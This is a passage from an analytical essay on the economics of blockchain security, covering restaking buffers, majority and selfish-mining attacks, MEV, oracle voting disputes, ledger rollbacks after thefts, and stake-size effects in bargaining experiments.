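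If the coins lose a fraction γ of their original value v with each attack, the threat is sufficient whenever the damage to the exchange's reputation would be worth more than γv. In the example, γv is $1,000, but for a payment of $10 million it would be $1 million. The threat therefore weakens as payments grow, unless the exchange's reputation also becomes more valuable.

The result also depends on the fight becoming less profitable over time. Moroz and colleagues cite an earlier informal analysis that did not assume this and concluded that counterattacks would not deter anyone. There is some evidence that victims fight back. In February 2020, Moroz and colleagues reported that four attacks on Bitcoin Gold, a small offshoot of Bitcoin, appeared to be counterattacks.

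### One deposit behind several promises

Deposits are cheaper if one deposit can support several services. This is called restaking, and EigenLayer is the best-known system for it. A validator who has already deposited coins to secure Ethereum might also use them to guarantee a data storage service, and agree to lose them if she cheats either one.

If one deposit backs several services, an attacker can cheat all of them and lose it only once. Suppose a deposit of 10 backs three services, and she could gain 4 by cheating any one of them. Each service looks safe on its own, because she would lose 10 to gain 4. But if she cheats all three at once, she gains 12 and still loses only 10.

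*Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) extends this reasoning to many validators. A network is secure if no group of validators could gain more by corrupting services together than the group has deposited. In one example, three validators with deposits of 1 each could gain 4 by corrupting four services. This exceeds their total deposit of 3, so the network is insecure.

A small accident can make a secure network profitable to attack. Suppose a service has two validators, with deposits of 1 and 99, and corrupting it takes both of them and gains 100. They would lose as much as they gained, so they stay honest. Then a software error destroys the smaller deposit. The other validator can now corrupt the service alone, gaining 100 and losing its deposit of 99. If it does, an accident that destroyed 1 per cent of the deposits will have led to the loss of the rest.

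The remedy is a buffer. Durvasula and Roughgarden require that for every group of validators and every set of services the group could corrupt,

(1 + γ) × gain from corruption ≤ the group's deposits,

where γ is the size of the buffer. If an accident then destroys a fraction ψ of all deposits, the total loss, including every attack that follows, is less than

(1 + 1/γ) × ψ.

For the proof, suppose that a group of validators attacks after the accident. They must gain more than their deposits. Before the accident, they and the validators who lost their deposits in it could together have corrupted the same services, so the condition applied to this larger group. Its combined deposits were therefore at least 1 + γ times the gain, and so more than 1 + γ times the attackers' own deposits. The attackers' deposits were thus less than 1/γ times those lost in the accident. The same limit applies to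 a chain of attacks, because together they count as one large attack.

With a 10 per cent buffer, an accident that destroys 0.1 per cent of deposits can lead to the loss of at most 1.1 per cent in total. Durvasula and Roughgarden also prove that no better guarantee is possible with the same buffer.

A service cannot ensure its own safety just by requiring larger deposits. Suppose three validators have deposits of 1 each, and each pair runs one service, which both must corrupt to gain 1. The deposits behind each service are twice what an attacker could gain from it. But if one validator disappears, the other two can corrupt all three services, gaining 3 and losing 2. The service run by those two becomes unsafe even though it never used the missing validator. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) makes the general point that the buffer a service needs can depend on any number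 of other services. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) proposes a different design, in which validators do not commit their whole deposit to every service and the remaining deposits adjust automatically after a loss.

All these calculations also require knowing how much an attacker could gain from each service. Durvasula and Roughgarden take those figures as given and call estimating them an open problem. Small errors matter when the buffer is thin. With a 10 per cent buffer, an accident that destroys 1 per cent of deposits can cause a total loss of at most 11 per cent. If the possible gains from corruption rise by 5 per cent and nobody adds to the deposits, that limit doubles to 22 per cent. If they rise by 10 per cent, the buffer is gone, and the same accident could lead to the loss of all deposits.

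## Attacks on working blockchains

Budish's condition implies that thieves should attack ledgers on which a majority costs little compared with what they could steal. No majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum is known to have succeeded. But Budish lists eight attacks between 2018 and 2021 on three smaller currencies that split off from them.

### Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic

In the largest known theft of this kind, an attacker took $18.6 million in May 2018 by double-spending Bitcoin Gold. The attacker sold coins on an exchange and then reversed the payment (Fortune, 2018). The sum stolen was about three-quarters of what Bitcoin Gold's users normally transferred in a day.

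Budish's list gives the length of the rewritten record for six of the eight attacks:

| Currency and date | Longest rewrite | Sum stolen | Rewards for that many blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | 22 blocks (about 4 hours) | $18.6 million | $16,000 |
| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | 140 blocks (half an hour) | $1.1 million | $3,000 |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | 16 blocks (under 3 hours) | $72,000 | $2,000 |
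| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | 3,700 blocks (13 hours) | $5.6 million | $88,000 |
| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | 4,200 blocks (15 hours) | $1.7 million | $97,000 |
| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | 7,000 blocks (25 hours) | Unknown | $147,000 |

The last column is a rough estimate of what each attack cost. It is the number of blocks multiplied by the value of the new coins in each, since free entry should keep miners' spending close to their rewards. Wherever the sum stolen is known, it was at least 17 times this estimate, and in May 2018 it was more than 1,000 times. An attacker who rents machines may pay more than honest miners and may need several rewrites, but these extra costs would have had to be very large to make the thefts unprofitable.

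The victims therefore spent little on security compared with what an attacker could steal. But the list includes only currencies that somebody attacked, so it can't show how many others were as cheap to attack but were left alone. It is also incomplete, since The Defiant cites MIT researchers who counted more than 40 rewrites of six or more blocks on small currencies in 2019 and 2020. Sources disagree even about the well-known cases. Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, describe the January 2019 episode as three attacks that rewrote thousands of blocks, while Budish lists one attack whose longest rewrite was 140 blocks.

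Higher prices do not seem to have attracted attackers. In all eight attacks, the currency was worth a third of its peak value or less. Ethereum Classic was worth less than $900 million each time it was attacked, and there is no record of an attack when it reached $15.6 billion in 2021. This is what the theory predicts if the block reward and the value of an attack both rise with the price. Exchanges may also have become more careful.

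The attacks did not destroy the currencies either. The total value of Ethereum Classic was $860 million just before the first attack of August 2020, $840 million before the second and $760 million before the third. Bitcoin SV was worth more before its second attack than before its first. Bitcoin Gold fell from $1.0 billion to $190 million between its two attacks, but the attacks were 20 months apart and most small currencies fell heavily in that time.

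All three currencies were mined with equipment that was plentiful elsewhere. Chainlink's *What Is a 51% Attack?* explains that attackers on Ethereum Classic could rent or redirect machines from Ethereum, a larger network that used the same mining puzzle and still relied on mining at the time. Bitcoin Gold's miners used ordinary graphics cards. Bitcoin SV's miners used the same specialised chips as Bitcoin's miners, who owned far more of them. Specialised equipment protects a currency only if most of it is already mining that currency. Otherwise an attacker can borrow enough for a few hours, and its owners can then go back to mining something else.

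### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Monero is a currency that hides who pays whom. Its miners use ordinary computer processors, so anyone who can attract enough computers can threaten it. Miners can combine their work and share the rewards in a mining pool. In August 2025 Qubic, another blockchain project, announced that its pool had taken 51 per cent of Monero's computing power.

Qubic attracted miners by paying them bonuses. It said it sold the Monero they earned and used some of the money for the bonuses and some to buy and destroy its own QUBIC tokens, which would tend to support the tokens' price. The arrangement resembles the bribery that Leshno and colleagues analysed, because each miner gains by joining and has little influence on the outcome.

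Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, tested the claim that Qubic held a majority by identifying the blocks it had mined. Monero's blocks do not record who mined them, so Lee and Kim combined patterns in the blocks, messages that Monero users had collected from Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic published later. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23 per cent. In ten periods when Qubic seemed to be interfering with the record, its share ranged from 24 to 38 per cent.

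Qubic's share of Monero blocks exceeded half in only a few individual hours, and never over a whole day. Monero adds only about 30 blocks an hour, so a pool with a third of the computing power will sometimes find more than half of them by luck. The measurements contradict reports by The Defiant and other outlets that Qubic had a sustained majority.

Qubic could still rewrite parts of the record. It replaced six blocks in August and later about 18, which delayed more than 100 payments. It did this by selfish mining, in which a pool hides its new blocks and keeps building on them. When the other miners are about to catch up, the pool publishes its longer chain, and their work is wasted.

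A six-block rewrite does not prove that a pool has a majority of the computing power, because a smaller pool can manage one by luck. A pool with 35 per cent has about a 1 in 540 chance of finding the next six blocks in a row. Monero adds about 720 blocks a day, so such a pool will have a run like that roughly once a day.

The campaign earned Qubic less than honest mining would have. Selfish mining always earns more than honest mining for a pool with over a third of the computing power, but Qubic averaged 28 per cent in the ten periods, and its blocks tended to reach other miners late. Over those periods and the gaps that followed them, it earned the rewards for 11,045 blocks, 4 per cent fewer than Lee and Kim would expect from honest mining. At least 11 times, two of Qubic's own blocks competed to follow the same earlier block, so at least one was wasted.

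Qubic may have wanted something other than mining rewards. Lee and Kim compare the campaign to a "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker benefits from damage to a rival currency, and suggest that the publicity may have been valuable in itself. Price changes brought Qubic no obvious benefit, as Monero fell by 1 per cent and QUBIC by 43 per cent between 1 August and 17 October. But if Qubic wanted publicity, Monero's designers could hardly have estimated the value of the attack, because that value lay outside Monero.

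Monero's users fought back by monitoring Qubic's network, reconstructing its hidden blocks and trying to publish them early. Qubic then encrypted its messages and withheld each block's payments until it published the block, so outsiders could no longer reconstruct blocks in time.

Changes to Monero itself were still proposals when Lee and Kim wrote. One would make hiding blocks less useful by reducing the advantage of blocks that arrive late, but it relies on honest blocks arriving promptly. Another, called detective mining, would have honest miners use Qubic's instructions to its own members to find its hidden chain and build on it. This is risky when the miners can't see which payments the hidden blocks contain, and it means deliberately extending an attacker's chain.

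### Control without the cost of mining

Some later attackers avoided the cost of a majority. In April 2026, attackers exploited a bug in a privacy feature of Litecoin, another mined currency. According to CryptoPotato's *Here's How Litecoin (LTC) Contained a Massive MWEB Exploit*, the bug stalled some miners who had updated their software, while others who had not updated kept extending an invalid version of the record, which grew to 13 blocks before the valid one replaced it. The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026) reports that attackers used the three-hour gap to attempt double-spends at services that exchange one cryptocurrency for another, some of which lost money. The attackers did not need to outspend the honest miners because the bug had stalled some of them.

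Thieves have also taken over other people's mining machines. *Hackers Have Been Remotely Hijacking Bitcoin Miners' Computing Power* (Torpey, 2026) describes attackers who rerouted internet traffic and impersonated a mining pool, so that the miners' machines worked for them. On 20 November 2026 they diverted up to 1.9 exahashes per second, less than 0.2 per cent of the whole network's power at the end of 2025. This was far too little to rewrite the record, and they used it to collect mining rewards. But anyone who could steal computing power on a much larger scale would avoid the running costs and the loss of the machines' value.

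Attackers have bought majorities most cheaply in votes over how to run a project. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough tokens to control Beanstalk Farms, a cryptocurrency project, and voted to send himself its funds. The project lost $182 million. Budish points out that the attacker paid only a flow cost, the cost of borrowing the tokens briefly. White describes a more recent case in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. Somebody spent $20,200 on voting tokens, gained control of programs that held $9.5 million, and moved $1.8 million out before the operators halted the system. Neutron had already gone into maintenance mode, so its votes were cheap, but its programs still held a lot of money.

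### Why Bitcoin and Ethereum have survived

Bitcoin also looks vulnerable by the test that the smaller currencies failed. In *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), David Rosenthal estimates that an average block carries about $120 million in payments, while the reward for each block was under $300,000 at the bitcoin price he used. He cites research which found that 90 per cent of Bitcoin's volume serves no real economic purpose, but even the other 10 per cent of a block's payments would be worth about 40 times the reward. If running costs were an attacker's only concern, double-spending should have been as tempting on Bitcoin as on Ethereum Classic.

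Equipment is probably the largest difference. Bitcoin's miners already own most of the chips that can mine it, so an outsider would have to buy new ones. Rosenthal considers an outsider who wants 30 per cent of the total computing power, enough for a slow attack that relies on luck. The machines would cost about $6.8 billion, and the leading manufacturer would need two years to make them on top of the replacements existing miners need. They would also need about 9.5 gigawatts of electricity, nearly twice the planned capacity of an enormous data centre Meta is building in Louisiana. Gaining a majority of the computing power would take more than twice as many machines.

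Ethereum was in a similar position before 2022. Its miners used graphics cards, which attackers could rent, but they used so many that no other currency's miners could have supplied a majority of the mining power. Since Ethereum abandoned mining, an attacker has had to acquire coins instead, and risks losing them to slashing unless he has two-thirds of all deposits.

Existing miners may also fear that an attack would crash the coin's price and devalue their machines. The evidence for such a crash is weak, since Ethereum Classic lost only about an eighth of its value between the first and third attacks on it in August 2020. But investors who hold bitcoin as a store of value might react more strongly to an attack.

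Anyone who stole hundreds of millions of dollars would also have to move the money through exchanges, which can identify customers and freeze accounts, and the victims would go to the police. Bitcoin's users might also agree to abandon the attacker's version of the record and cancel his coins, although Bitcoin was supposed to make all such help unnecessary.

Criminals also have easier targets, so a thief with the skills to attack Bitcoin may earn more elsewhere. The largest majority attack in Budish's list took $18.6 million, while thefts using stolen keys or faulty code have often taken more than $100 million. In 2022, attackers took $625 million from a service that moved funds between blockchains.

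All these explanations predict that nobody will attack, so the absence of attacks can't show which of them matters most. It also doesn't show how much larger the prize would have to be before attacking Bitcoin or Ethereum became worthwhile.

### Betting on a crash

An attacker could bet that bitcoin's price will fall and then attack the blockchain to cause the fall. He might buy options that gain value when the price drops, or sell futures, which are contracts to trade at a price fixed in advance. His profit would depend on the size of his bet and how far the price fell, and he would not have to double-spend.

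Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Goharshady argued in 2024 that this makes Bitcoin insecure. They estimated that enough mining machines for a majority of the computing power would cost about $6.77 billion, and that a smaller share could also reverse six blocks if the attacker was willing to wait. They concluded that an attack would be possible and profitable, because traders bought and sold more than 1,000 times that amount in Bitcoin options and futures each year.

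Trading volume is a poor guide to what an attacker could win, because the same contract can change hands many times. The attacker also needs someone who will take the other side of each bet and can pay if they lose. Rosenthal agrees with the technical analysis but doubts that anyone could place a large enough bet.

Rosenthal supposes that an attack costs $7.5 billion and that the attacker wants to earn twice that from a 20 per cent fall in bitcoin's price. He estimates that the attacker would have to bet against about $83 billion of bitcoin. In the year before he wrote, outstanding bets peaked at about $56 billion on unregulated exchanges and less than $20 billion on the main regulated one.

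If the attacker put down a tenth of the sum, a rise in the price could also hurt him. A rise of 8 per cent would use up four-fifths of his deposit, and the exchange might then close his position at a loss. Rosenthal finds that this would have happened within the month to nine of twelve such bets, one placed at the start of each month in 2025. An attack with 30 per cent of the computing power might need 34 days to have a 95 per cent chance of success. Even if the attack worked, traders on the losing side might be unable to pay, in which case exchanges reduce the winners' gains.

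Wang and colleagues estimated how much an attacker could withdraw. In their model, the traders who normally take the other side of bets become suspicious as the attacker's position grows, and leave the market. In simulations based on past crises, they typically noticed within about 80 minutes. The model also accounts for official surveillance, limits on the size of bets, and how much money exchanges have to pay winners. By their estimate, an attacker in January 2026 could have collected at most about $1.02 billion, while the machines and energy would have cost $24.1 billion.

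That comparison assumes an attacker who buys everything. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) puts the cost of rewriting a day of Bitcoin's record at no more than about $310 million. If that estimate is right and still roughly applies, the $1.02 billion would make the attack profitable. Estimates of the cost of an attack therefore range from $310 million to $24.1 billion, depending on the method and the attacker. The size of the network is also uncertain, since Rosenthal's figure for the end of 2025 is about one and a half times the one Wang and colleagues use for early January 2026.

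An existing pool with 30 per cent of the computing power could attack much more cheaply than an outsider. There is a 95 per cent probability that it would give up at most about $425 million in rewards while it mined in secret. If the price then stayed 20 per cent lower for a year, Rosenthal estimates that the pool would lose nearly $1.5 billion more, although a fifth of its yearly rewards is only about $0.9 billion at the price he uses elsewhere. The total cost would be between $1.3 billion and $2 billion, a little more than Wang and colleagues think an attacker could collect.

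The market for such bets can grow quickly. Kaiko's *Measuring Risk in Crypto Options* reports that the value of outstanding options on BlackRock's Bitcoin fund rose from $1.5 billion one day after their launch in November 2024 to a peak of $53.3 billion in October 2025. Wang and colleagues think an attacker could extract at most $3.5 billion through such funds, so most of that money would be out of reach. But a larger market can increase the gain from sabotage without raising the block reward, which is a case of relative growth.

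A miner's loss from sabotage may shrink at the same time. The number of new bitcoins per block will halve again around April 2028, which will reduce the future income a pool has to lose. AI companies also want miners' buildings and electricity supplies, so these could keep much of their value after a crash. Rosenthal suggests a pool with worn-out machines might consider an attack shortly before the halving as a way to leave the business. He still expects other miners to catch it, because they would notice that a pool which used to find almost one block in three had stopped publishing any.

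## Rule-breaking by those who run the ledgers

An outsider needs a majority of the computing power or deposits to rewrite a ledger. The people who run it can profit from much smaller powers that someone has to hold, such as putting payments in order or telling a betting program who won an election. Their pay is fairly steady, but the gain from abusing these powers depends on how much money is passing through.

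### What the order of transactions is worth

Whoever adds a block to a ledger chooses which waiting transactions go into it and in what order. On Ethereum, where programs trade tokens automatically, that order can determine who makes a profit. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the most that someone can earn on top of the normal block reward by choosing, inserting and ordering transactions.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* compares this to a dishonest auctioneer. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the sealed bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who reads the bids first can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 39 more.

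A trader on a blockchain also reveals her plans before they take effect. Suppose she orders $10,000 of a token and will accept a price up to 1 per cent above the current one. Someone who controls the order of transactions can buy first, push the price up by 1 per cent, let her buy, and then sell. She pays about $100 too much, and most of it goes to that person. On a $10 million order with the same tolerance, she would lose about $100,000, but the normal reward for the block would be the same. The protocol doesn't penalize this, because it lets whoever adds the block choose the order of transactions.

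*Flash Boys 2.0* (Philip Daian and colleagues, 2019) documented trading bots on Ethereum that bid against each other for early places in a block. It coined the term "miner extractable value", after the miners who ran Ethereum at the time. It also warned that large profits could give miners a reason to rewrite the record. A miner who saw a profitable trade in the newest block could replace that block with his own version and take the profit.

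A simple calculation shows how large the prize has to be. Suppose a miner has a share α of the computing power, each block pays a reward R, and replacing the newest block would bring him a prize M. He has to find two blocks before anyone else finds one. When he finds the first, he could add it honestly and be sure of R, with a chance α of earning R again on the next block. If he tries to replace the newest block instead, he has a chance α of finding the second block and collecting two rewards and the prize. Otherwise he gets nothing. The attempt pays if

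α × (2R + M) > R + αR,

which simplifies to M > R × (1 − α)/α. A miner with a third of the computing power would need a prize worth more than two block rewards, and a miner with a tenth would need more than nine.

Prizes have been far larger than that. Kaihua Qin, Liyi Zhou and Arthur Gervais, in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (2021), counted about $540 million of such profits on Ethereum over 32 months. The largest was $4.1 million, more than 600 times the block reward. By the formula above, it would have tempted a miner with only 0.2 per cent of the computing power. His attempt would almost certainly have failed, but he would have lost little by trying.

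Ethereum's miners are not known to have rewritten blocks for this purpose. They could profit more easily from traders, who were already paying them for good positions in a block. Flashbots, a company that builds software for this market, counted about $675 million of extracted value between January 2020 and September 2022, when mining on Ethereum ended. All these totals are minimums, because researchers can count only the kinds of trade they can recognise. They have also become harder to compile as more traders send their orders to block producers privately.

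### A $25 million gain and a penalty of one coin

Most Ethereum validators now leave the search for MEV to specialists, who assemble profitable blocks and bid to have them added. A validator who could see a block before committing to it could copy the profitable trades and keep the proceeds, so software called MEV-Boost hides the contents until he has signed. If he then signs a different block for the same turn, the protocol slashes his deposit.

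In April 2023 a validator broke this promise. It used a software bug to see the contents of a block, replaced them and took about $25 million from bots that profited by trading around other people's orders.

Ethereum's penalty for signing two blocks grows with the number of validators caught at around the same time, since its designers were mainly worried about coordinated attacks on the ledger. An offender acting alone lost one thirty-second of a deposit of 32 ether, and had to leave. Ether cost about $1,800 at the time:

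| Possible penalty | Amount | Gain as a multiple of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What a lone offender lost | 1 ether, or $1,800 | About 14,000 |
| The validator's whole deposit | 32 ether, or $58,000 | About 430 |
| The deposits of all 16 validators that prosecutors linked to the scheme | 512 ether, or $920,000 | About 27 |

Even the harshest of these penalties would have been far too small to deter the theft. The earlier slashing calculations concerned attackers who need at least a third of all deposits and so have billions of dollars to lose. Here, a single validator could gain a very large sum because of what one block happened to contain.

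Requiring larger deposits would be very expensive. Ethereum had more than 500,000 validators in April 2023. If each had needed to deposit $25 million to cover the worst case, the total would have exceeded $12 trillion, many times the value of all ether in existence. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* argues that monitoring and penalties work badly when a few prizes are far larger than the rest, and cites a $20 million loss from this kind of mismatch. It describes an alternative in which cryptography proves that a program has followed its rules, which makes cheating impossible rather than costly. In 2023 such proofs could already cover a small language model, but they made it run 10 to 20 times slower.

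Developers fixed the bug that had exposed the block but left the penalty unchanged, so any further deterrence had to come from the courts. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and other crimes. Their lawyers called the scheme a legitimate trading strategy, and in late 2025 the jury could not agree on a verdict.

On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She ruled that prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation by the brothers, which the fraud charges required. She added that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. She did not decide whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not used.

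The ruling matters for anyone who relies on the law to deter cheating that a small deposit would not. The brothers spent two and a half years under indictment, which is a serious hardship, and a future offender might face different charges or a new law. But someone who expects other judges to agree with Clarke has much less reason to fear a fraud charge, so the main remaining deterrent is the slashing penalty, which was one coin.

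### Votes that settle bets

A program can hold the money in a bet, but it cannot determine who won an election or whether two governments have signed a treaty. Polymarket, a website where people bet on such events, settles disputed results through a voting system called UMA. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on the correct answer, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they have locked up. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose a little.

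UMA's designers based its security on a version of the honesty condition, under which buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting it. The condition is hard to maintain, because bets grow as Polymarket attracts more customers, while the price of UMA's tokens depends on what investors expect UMA itself to earn.

Polymarket users traded about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. No deal had been signed, but in March a vote by token holders settled the bet as "Yes". Users blamed a large holder who had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket agreed that the result contradicted its own guidance, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure.

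Most holders of UMA's tokens did not vote, so the $7 million market was protected by much less than the roughly $100 million that all the tokens were worth. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, only about 20 million were used to vote, and half of those were worth around $13 million. The large holder's tokens were worth perhaps $6.5 million.

He also did not have to spend that money, because a voter who corrupts a result keeps his tokens and loses only if their price falls. Someone with tokens worth $6.5 million who could win a $1 million bet by corrupting the vote would come out ahead unless the scandal cut the token's price by more than about 15 per cent. The large holder in the minerals case would therefore have had little to lose by cheating, but there is no proof that he had bet on the outcome, and some voters may have read the question differently.

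A dispute four months later involved far more money, with Polymarket's users trading more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a dark jacket that many newspapers called a suit, but UMA's voters decided it was not one. The volume of bets was about twice the value of all UMA's tokens.

The $200 million in trading volume overstates what a dishonest voter could have won, as it does with bitcoin futures, and a voter gains only from his own bets. The question was also ambiguous enough for honest people to disagree. Still, the sum at risk had clearly grown much faster than the value of the tokens meant to protect it, and nobody adjusts that value to the size of each bet.

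Votes that control a project's funds have the same weakness, as the buyers of votes in Beanstalk and Neutron showed.

### Promises never to rewrite the record

Blockchain users often describe the record as immutable, meaning that nobody will ever alter a confirmed payment. This promise lets a seller who has been paid ship the goods without worrying that the payment will disappear. But it holds only while the operators are willing to keep it, because if enough of them agree to run new software, they can change anything in the record.

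Ethereum's operators broke the ledger's rules shortly before its first anniversary. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum, and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the coins for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. In July most of them adopted new software that returned the money to investors and left all other payments unchanged.

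A minority considered this change to the record a betrayal and continued with the original, in which the attacker kept the coins. Their ledger became Ethereum Classic. Few miners joined it, which made its record easier for thieves to change, and it later suffered repeated majority attacks.

The Cronos blockchain, which has close links to the exchange Crypto.com, went much further in August 2026. An attacker drove up the price of a little-traded token about a hundredfold within minutes, then used it as collateral to borrow other people's money from Tectonic, a lending service on Cronos. Early reports put the loss at about $74 million, but Cronos later put it at $120.4 million, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026).

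The validators stopped the ledger and restored it to the last block before the attack. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, reports that they discarded about 11,000 blocks, or one hour and 54 minutes of transactions. The rollback recovered $111.2 million, but it also cancelled every unrelated payment made in that time and could not recover $9.19 million that had already moved to other blockchains.

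Operators have responded very differently to other thefts:

| Theft | Sum taken | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO, on Ethereum, June 2016 | About $50 million | Returned the stolen coins, left other payments alone |
| Bybit, mostly on Ethereum, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Left the record as it was |
| Cetus, on Sui, May 2025 | $223 million | Froze most of the stolen assets |
| Flow, December 2025 | $3.9 million | Planned to rewind the ledger, then decided against it |
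| Tectonic, on Cronos, August 2026 | $120.4 million | Cancelled nearly two hours of all transactions |
| Binance, on ten ledgers, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Froze a small part on one ledger; Bitcoin and Ethereum did not rewind |

Whether operators break their promise seems to depend more on the size of the theft relative to the ledger than on the amount of money stolen. They reversed the DAO theft, which took over 4 per cent of all the ether in existence. They did not reverse the Binance and Bybit thefts, despite the large sums involved, and the Bybit thieves took less than half a per cent of all ether. Ethereum's users have also become less willing to intervene. In November 2017 somebody accidentally locked up more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million, in faulty wallets, and a proposal to release it failed.

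Rewinding or halting a ledger is also harder when more people have to agree to it. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist rewinding because thousands of independent miners or validators could hardly coordinate it, not because mathematics guarantees it. Cronos has few validators, and White points out in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Crypto.com controls many of them, so halting the ledger was relatively easy. In the terms used for commitment devices, immutability is close to a hard commitment when a ledger has thousands of independent operators, but a soft one when a single company can persuade most of them.

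### Failure of commitment or safety valve

Cronos Network (2026) called its rollback an emergency action by validator consensus to protect users. The strongest practical argument for such actions is that they make theft less profitable. The attacker borrowed $120.4 million and escaped with $9.19 million, or about 8 per cent. An attack that cost $10 million to prepare would return twelve times its cost on a ledger whose operators never intervened, but would lose money if thieves could expect to keep only 8 per cent every time.

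The attackers who stole from Binance accepted a loss to keep some of the money from being frozen. North Korean hackers probably took control of the exchange's signing systems, so the ledgers recorded what looked like valid payments. Companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them, and they did. But *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes how the attackers first exchanged $325 million of freezable coins for about $285 million of ether, which nobody can freeze, losing 12 per cent. In total, issuers and others froze about $2.8 billion, including some $30 million that an emergency council seized on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. The attackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin. Binance then obtained a court order in Abu Dhabi to freeze up to $6.5 billion of assets (Malinga, 2026, *Binance secures order to freeze stolen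 $6.5bn crypto*).

Opponents of reversals reply that they harm honest people. Someone who sold a car for coins during the two cancelled hours on Cronos would have lost both the car and the payment. A rewind can also duplicate money. If a user moved $1 million from a ledger to another blockchain an hour before the rewind, he would get the original $1 million back and keep the copy, leaving the service that moved it $1 million short. Flow's partners raised this danger in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery*. Flow chose to restrict the suspect accounts and destroy the counterfeit tokens instead of rewinding its ledger, as cryptonewz (2025) reported.

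A deeper objection is that operators who can cancel a thief's transactions can cancel anyone's. A rollback is technically the same act as a double-spending attack. A dishonest operator could sell coins for dollars, declare an emergency and get his coins back. He could also accept a bribe to declare one, or give in to a government that wanted a payment undone. On a ledger like Cronos, operators are deterred mainly because the company behind it is known, can be sued and would lose customers. These are the ordinary protections of reputation and law, and they weaken if cheating would bring in more than the business is worth.

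Both sides are partly right, because they are judging different kinds of intervention. When operators improvise a reversal after a theft, they break a promise that other people had relied on, and nobody knows how large the next theft must be before they do it again. Using a limited power to intervene that was announced in advance breaks no promise. On Sui, for example, validators froze $163 million after the Cetus theft without cancelling other people's payments, according to Digital Money Box's *Blockchain security firm releases Cetus hack post-mortem report*. If Sui had published in advance when validators may freeze an account, users could have considered that risk before they traded.

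Some services are now adopting such rules. Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto's Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026) reports that Unit, which moves assets between blockchains, introduced delays on all deposits and withdrawals the day after the Binance theft, and that users of Aave, a large lending service, asked for limits on how much money can flow out at once. Tian Zeng, who runs a cryptocurrency hedge fund, suggested settling trades after about an hour. The Binance attacker made his $325 million exchange in roughly 20 minutes, so an hour's delay might have stopped it. A withdrawal limit also caps the gain from any one theft, however much money the service holds. But honest customers have to wait as well, and those moving the largest sums will wait longest.

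## Experiments with people, in the laboratory and outside it

Nobody can tell from a blockchain theft whether the thief would have stolen a smaller sum. Experimenters can come closer to an answer by having similar people play the same game for different sums. In most of these games, the players are strangers who will never meet again and cheating goes unpunished, so players who cared only about money would cheat at every stake. Many people cooperate anyway, so experimenters can use these games to measure the moral part of the loss from defection, such as guilt, and see whether it grows as fast as the prize.

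Most of the experiments multiply every payoff by the same number, which should not affect people's choices according to standard utility theory. A few raise only the temptation to cheat.

### Dividing a sum of money

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. Dictators give away about 28 per cent on average. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Offers in industrialised countries average 40 to 50 per cent.

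In *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) combined 31 comparisons of low and high stakes, with 3,233 participants in all. They left out games with imaginary money. For each comparison, they divided the difference between the average shares offered at low and high stakes by the standard deviation, a measure of how much offers vary from person to person. A result of 0.8 would count as a large effect.

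The size of the stakes had practically no effect in ultimatum games (0.02 standard deviations). In dictator games, people gave a slightly smaller share when more money was at stake, with an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. If gifts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, that would be a fall of 3.5 points, for example from 28 to 24.5 per cent.

The high stakes were often modest. In the typical dictator experiment they were $20, or 4.5 times the low stakes, and in the typical ultimatum experiment they were $100, or ten times the low stakes. Dictator experiments with a wider gap between low and high stakes tended to find a larger effect. From this trend, Larney and colleagues estimate that raising the stakes a hundredfold would produce an effect of 0.44, and that producing a large effect would require raising them more than a thousandfold. But the trend is based on only 18 comparisons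 and is barely statistically significant.

Two results from Bangladesh show how unreliable the small experiments are. Each had 45 participants and compared 100 taka, about a day's wage, with 10,000 taka. When participants decided how much to give, the effect was 1.10, the largest in the collection. It was −0.10 when they decided how much to take from the other player, meaning they were slightly more generous at the higher stake.

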